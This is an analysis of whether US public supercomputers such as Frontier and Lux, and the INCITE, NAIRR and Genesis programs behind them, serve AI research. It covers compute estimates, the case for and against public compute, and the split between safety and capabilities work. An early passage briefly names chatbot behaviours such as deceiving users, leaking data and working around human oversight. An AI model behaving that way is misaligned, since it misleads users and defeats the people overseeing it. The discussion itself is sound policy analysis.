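Zhang's project has "trustworthy" in its title, meaning that people can rely on the model's scientific predictions. It isn't a safety project as most AI safety researchers use the term. Deep-learning models of turbulence are fast, but they often fail on flows unlike those in their training data. Zhang's team wants a model that stays accurate across many kinds of flow and that other scientists can adapt with little extra data. The team has already tested its training code on 32,768 of Frontier's GPUs.

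People who ask whether a general-purpose model such as a chatbot is trustworthy usually want to know about its behavior as well as its accuracy, for example whether it deceives users, helps with dangerous requests, leaks private data or works around human oversight. An accurate model can still do all of these things, though a turbulence model has no opportunity to do most of them.

None of the 51 Frontier fact sheets for 2026 describes a project on the safe behavior of general-purpose models. The closest is Crivelli's, which describes plans to develop methods that help doctors understand the model's output. At Argonne, the plans for AuroraGPT include training "aligned chat-based interfaces," but as one step in building a scientific assistant.

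## Does this kind of public computing serve AI research?

An INCITE award provides far more computing than most university groups could buy, but far less than AI companies use to train their leading models. Training runs are usually measured in arithmetic operations, so converting an award's node-hours into operations shows more clearly what AI research it can support.

### What 600,000 node-hours can do

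The University of Maryland's 2024 award included 600,000 node-hours on Frontier. The number of operations in an award is:

node-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second per node × fraction of peak achieved

AMD's slides in Hot Chips' *AMD Instinct™ MI200 Series Accelerator and Node Architectures* (2022) list a peak of 383 trillion operations a second in BF16 for each of a Frontier node's four accelerators, or about 1.53 × 10^15 per node. Real programs run well below the peak. At 30 percent of peak, the award comes to:

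600,000 × 3,600 × 1.53 × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 10^24 operations

The Maryland team's tests suggest that 30 percent of peak is reasonable. Its reported speeds work out to about 41 percent on 512 GPUs, 36 percent on 8,192 and 22 percent on 32,768. A team would therefore get more training from the same award by using fewer nodes for longer, although Frontier's queue favors very large jobs.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations. The Maryland award is about 1 percent of that ceiling. Many of the models used considerably less, so the gap is smaller for some of them. Kaplan's statement allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion thread, that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.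 A team would need all of Frontier for more than eight months to reach 10^26 operations at 30 percent of peak.

Two rules of thumb help estimate how much research a given number of operations can support. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running a trained model takes about two.

| Task | Operations | Share of the award |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 405-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.2% |
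| Train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10^22 | 4% |
| Process 1 trillion tokens of text with a 70-billion-parameter model | 1.4 × 10^23 | 14% |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens | 10^24 | 100% |
| Train a model at Anthropic's 10^26 ceiling | 10^26 | 10,000% |

An award of this size is plenty for evaluating existing models, even though models use GPUs less efficiently when generating text than when processing it. It also suits interpretability research, which involves running a model many times while recording or changing what happens inside it. A group could train more than 20 models the size of the larger RedPajama-INCITE model, varying the training data or method each time to see how their behavior changes. Or the group could train one model about as large as the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in 2023.

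An allocation of 600,000 node-hours on Frontier could not reproduce a leading model of 2026. The machine can fit a huge model. Oak Ridge trained one with a trillion parameters on 3,072 of Frontier's GPUs, according to The Next Platform's *Sometimes The Best AI Accelerator Is The 37,888 GPUs You Already Have*. But 600,000 node-hours would train a conventional model of that size on only about 165 billion tokens, less than a sixth of the number used to train the 7-billion-parameter RedPajama model.

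The final training run is also only part of the cost, because companies run many experiments beforehand. They also have unpublished data and training methods. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. An average INCITE award is worth several million dollars.

### The case for public compute

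Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI began calling for a national research cloud in 2020. In *Building a National AI Research Resource*, Ho, King, Wald and colleagues (2021) set out the institute's plan to give academic researchers both computing power and easier access to government data. Without these, they argued, researchers would keep leaving universities for companies, and commercial interests would increasingly decide which questions the field studied.

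The federal task force that planned NAIRR made a similar case. According to *The NAIRR Report* (Sakhaee and Wiley, 2023), only a few well-funded companies and universities could train large models. The task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, about a quarter of what Anthropic now spends on computing in three months. It wanted to bring in researchers from more places and backgrounds, and to support work on trustworthy AI.

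Public compute could also make AI companies easier to check. A company decides which of its own tests to publish, and it has little reason to look for problems that would embarrass it. Researchers with their own access to computing can repeat its experiments or study questions it has ignored. They can also publish everything they make, as the RedPajama team did with its training data.

Surveys support the claim that academics are short of computing, though less strongly than advocates sometimes suggest. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing at 3 or lower out of 5. But the team also found that academics can do more with a few GPUs, used carefully, than many of them assume. The developers of Pythia-1B, a small language model, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days.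 Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four GPUs could do the same in 18 days.

*The Main Resource is the Human* (Musser et al., 2023), an earlier and larger survey, asked more than 400 AI researchers in universities and industry what held back their work. More of them named a lack of talented people than a lack of computing. Their answers mostly reflect the field before the boom in large language models, so computing may matter more now. Still, a free allocation on Frontier does little for a group that has nobody to adapt its code to the machine.

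### Who gets the money

Some critics expected NAIRR to strengthen the companies it was supposed to counterbalance. AI Now Institute's *Democratize AI?* (2021) presents a submission to the government by AI Now and Data & Society, two institutes that study technology's effects on society. AI Now argued that NAIRR would have to license its infrastructure from the large technology companies in the short to medium term, and that this would "expand and entrench" their power. The two institutes wanted the government to pause the launch, according to FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*. Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, was still skeptical after the pilot had begun, according to Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

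The pilot partly supports this objection, since even some ORNL scientists have used it to get computing from NVIDIA. The objection applies less to Summit and Frontier because, although DOE paid companies to build them, the government owns them and decides who may use them. Concern about dependence on cloud companies is therefore an argument for more machines like Frontier.

Others would rather spend the money on cloud credits or newer GPUs. Researchers could start within days on NVIDIA hardware, instead of waiting months for INCITE. Frontier's chips are also old by AI standards. The NVIDIA H100, a GPU from 2022, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, according to The Next Platform. A whole Frontier node has the peak speed of only about one and a half H100s, and the Maryland award equals roughly 930,000 H100-hours. Renting that much H100 time at an assumed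 $2.50 an hour would cost $2.3 million.

That is a modest price for a grant program, but DOE would not necessarily save $2.3 million by giving out credits instead, because it has already bought Frontier, mainly for simulations, and has to run it anyway. Owning a machine that stays busy also tends to be cheaper than renting one. Ho and colleagues estimated that renting comparable hardware from a commercial cloud for five years would cost several times as much as Summit. Credits make more sense for small or urgent projects and for those that need NVIDIA chips. Ho and colleagues recommended using both, offering credits first while the government tried out its own infrastructure.

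### Competition with simulation science

Frontier is oversubscribed, so each large AI project displaces about one simulation project, probably one that reviewers considered worth doing. There is also a special reason to give simulations time on the machine: many need the double-precision arithmetic at which Frontier excels, while AI can run on cheaper, less precise hardware.

So far simulation has lost little computing time to AI, about 7 percent of INCITE's Frontier hours for 2026. The two kinds of work also overlap, since many simulation teams use machine learning. The conflict would become more serious if AI's share grew quickly while total hours stayed the same.

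### Safety, capabilities and access to models

Cheap computing might speed up work on AI capabilities as much as safety research. The Maryland award supported safety research through its study of memorization, and capabilities work through its AxoNN training software.

INCITE awards are too small for a team to train a model that rivals the leading ones, but a team can publish a method that a company then uses at much larger scale. Kaplan says better algorithms have driven recent gains in capabilities more than extra computing has. If so, ideas from small experiments could matter a great deal.

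Funders could give more computing time to safety projects, as the NAIRR pilot did in its first call, but deciding what counts as safety is difficult. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define capabilities work at AI companies because they want to restrict it. They concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy to identify exactly which activities will improve capabilities, and preferred to count doubtful cases as capabilities work. A public program that followed the same rule would turn away some useful safety research. It could instead judge how much each project would add to what companies already do. Studies of memorization or deception would probably do well on that test, while general improvements in training speed would not.

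For some safety questions, access to companies' models matters more than computing time. Interpretability researchers need a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and companies usually keep the weights of their best models secret. An outsider can question such a model over the internet with almost no computing, but cannot examine how it reaches its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need access to a model's internals and information about how the developer built it. More time on Frontier would not provide that access or information.

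Once researchers have a model's weights, computing is what limits them. Storing a 405-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format takes about 810 gigabytes, not counting working memory, and the GPUs in a Frontier node hold 512 gigabytes. Experiments on open models of this size are beyond most university groups' own hardware but use only a tiny part of an INCITE award. Public computing is therefore most useful for studying open models, and it would be more useful if companies gave vetted researchers deeper access to closed ones.

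### Lux and the Genesis Mission

Lux, DOE's newest machine at Oak Ridge, is much better suited to AI than Frontier but harder for an independent AI researcher to use. It ranked 14th on the November 2026 Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that it was live.

OLCF describes Lux as a system of more than 500 nodes with eight AMD MI355X GPUs each. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a 405-billion-parameter model fits on a single node with memory left over. Lux's peak for training is 20 exaflops in FP8, a format with half as many bits as BF16. Frontier's BF16 peak is about 15 exaflops, from almost 20 times as many nodes. The comparison favors Lux because its figure is for a lower precision, but 20 exaflops is still a remarkable amount of AI computing for a machine of its size.

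Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year. Half go to the Genesis Mission, and the other half are for paid use. OLCF does not specify a share for INCITE, ALCC or NAIRR.

The White House announced the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The DOE-led program aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). ORNL's *The Genesis Mission* describes a plan to connect computing, data and experimental facilities at the 17 national laboratories. The main goals are discovery science, national security and energy, and they do not include research on the safety of general-purpose AI.

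Outside researchers can still benefit. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 Genesis projects and national laboratories lead 87, according to the Taiwanese technology site TechNews' *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) raised the first-year total to 297 in October. This group is broader than the one building large AI models on Frontier in 2026, where national laboratories lead every such project. However, the Genesis teams won funding to apply AI to DOE's scientific problems, and many may not need Lux. If all 297 shared the Genesis half equally, each would get about 5,900 node-hours a year. At 30 percent of the FP8 peak, each share would provide a quarter as many operations as the Maryland award.

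Most academic groups cannot afford the paid half. The minimum purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, or 1.4 million GPU-hours, which would cost $1.4 million even at $1 per GPU-hour. Buyers can keep their results private. They can also choose when to start and whether to run many small jobs or a few large ones, flexibility that AI researchers lack on Frontier.

AMD is paying part of the cost of Lux. It will use some of the paid half for its own development and testing and offer another portion to new partners. Lockwood, who keeps notes on supercomputers, understands that AMD will buy its time from ORNL roughly at cost. Oracle was also a partner when DOE announced the machine in October 2025, but Lockwood noticed that references to the company disappeared around early 2026. AI Now's objection applies more to Lux than to Frontier, because AMD is not only a supplier for Lux but also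 an investor with a say in who uses part of the machine. In return, DOE got a modern AI system about a year after announcing it, without paying the full price.

Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the Genesis Mission, argues that the government needs much more of this capacity. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* reports that he has been especially vocal about a gap in federal AI supercomputing. In the same article, Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, warns against treating Genesis as a substitute for other agencies' research. Critics in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) find Genesis' goals hard to reconcile with cuts to federal science agencies. Gil told Zhang that reports of his office diverting research money to Genesis were wrong. Because NSF leads NAIRR,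 cuts at NSF could matter more to AI researchers outside DOE's fields than anything Lux adds.

### Discovery

Discovery, due in 2028, may do more for outside users. ORNL describes it as a much faster successor to Frontier, built by HPE with new AMD processors and GPUs for simulation and AI together. AMD (2025) puts the combined public and private investment in Lux and Discovery at $1 billion. ORNL lists Discovery among the core systems of the Genesis Mission but does not appear to have published how it will divide the machine's time. If DOE keeps Frontier's rules, INCITE will award 60 percent of Discovery's time in open competition. If DOE follows the Lux model, researchers whose work falls outside the Genesis Mission will have to pay.
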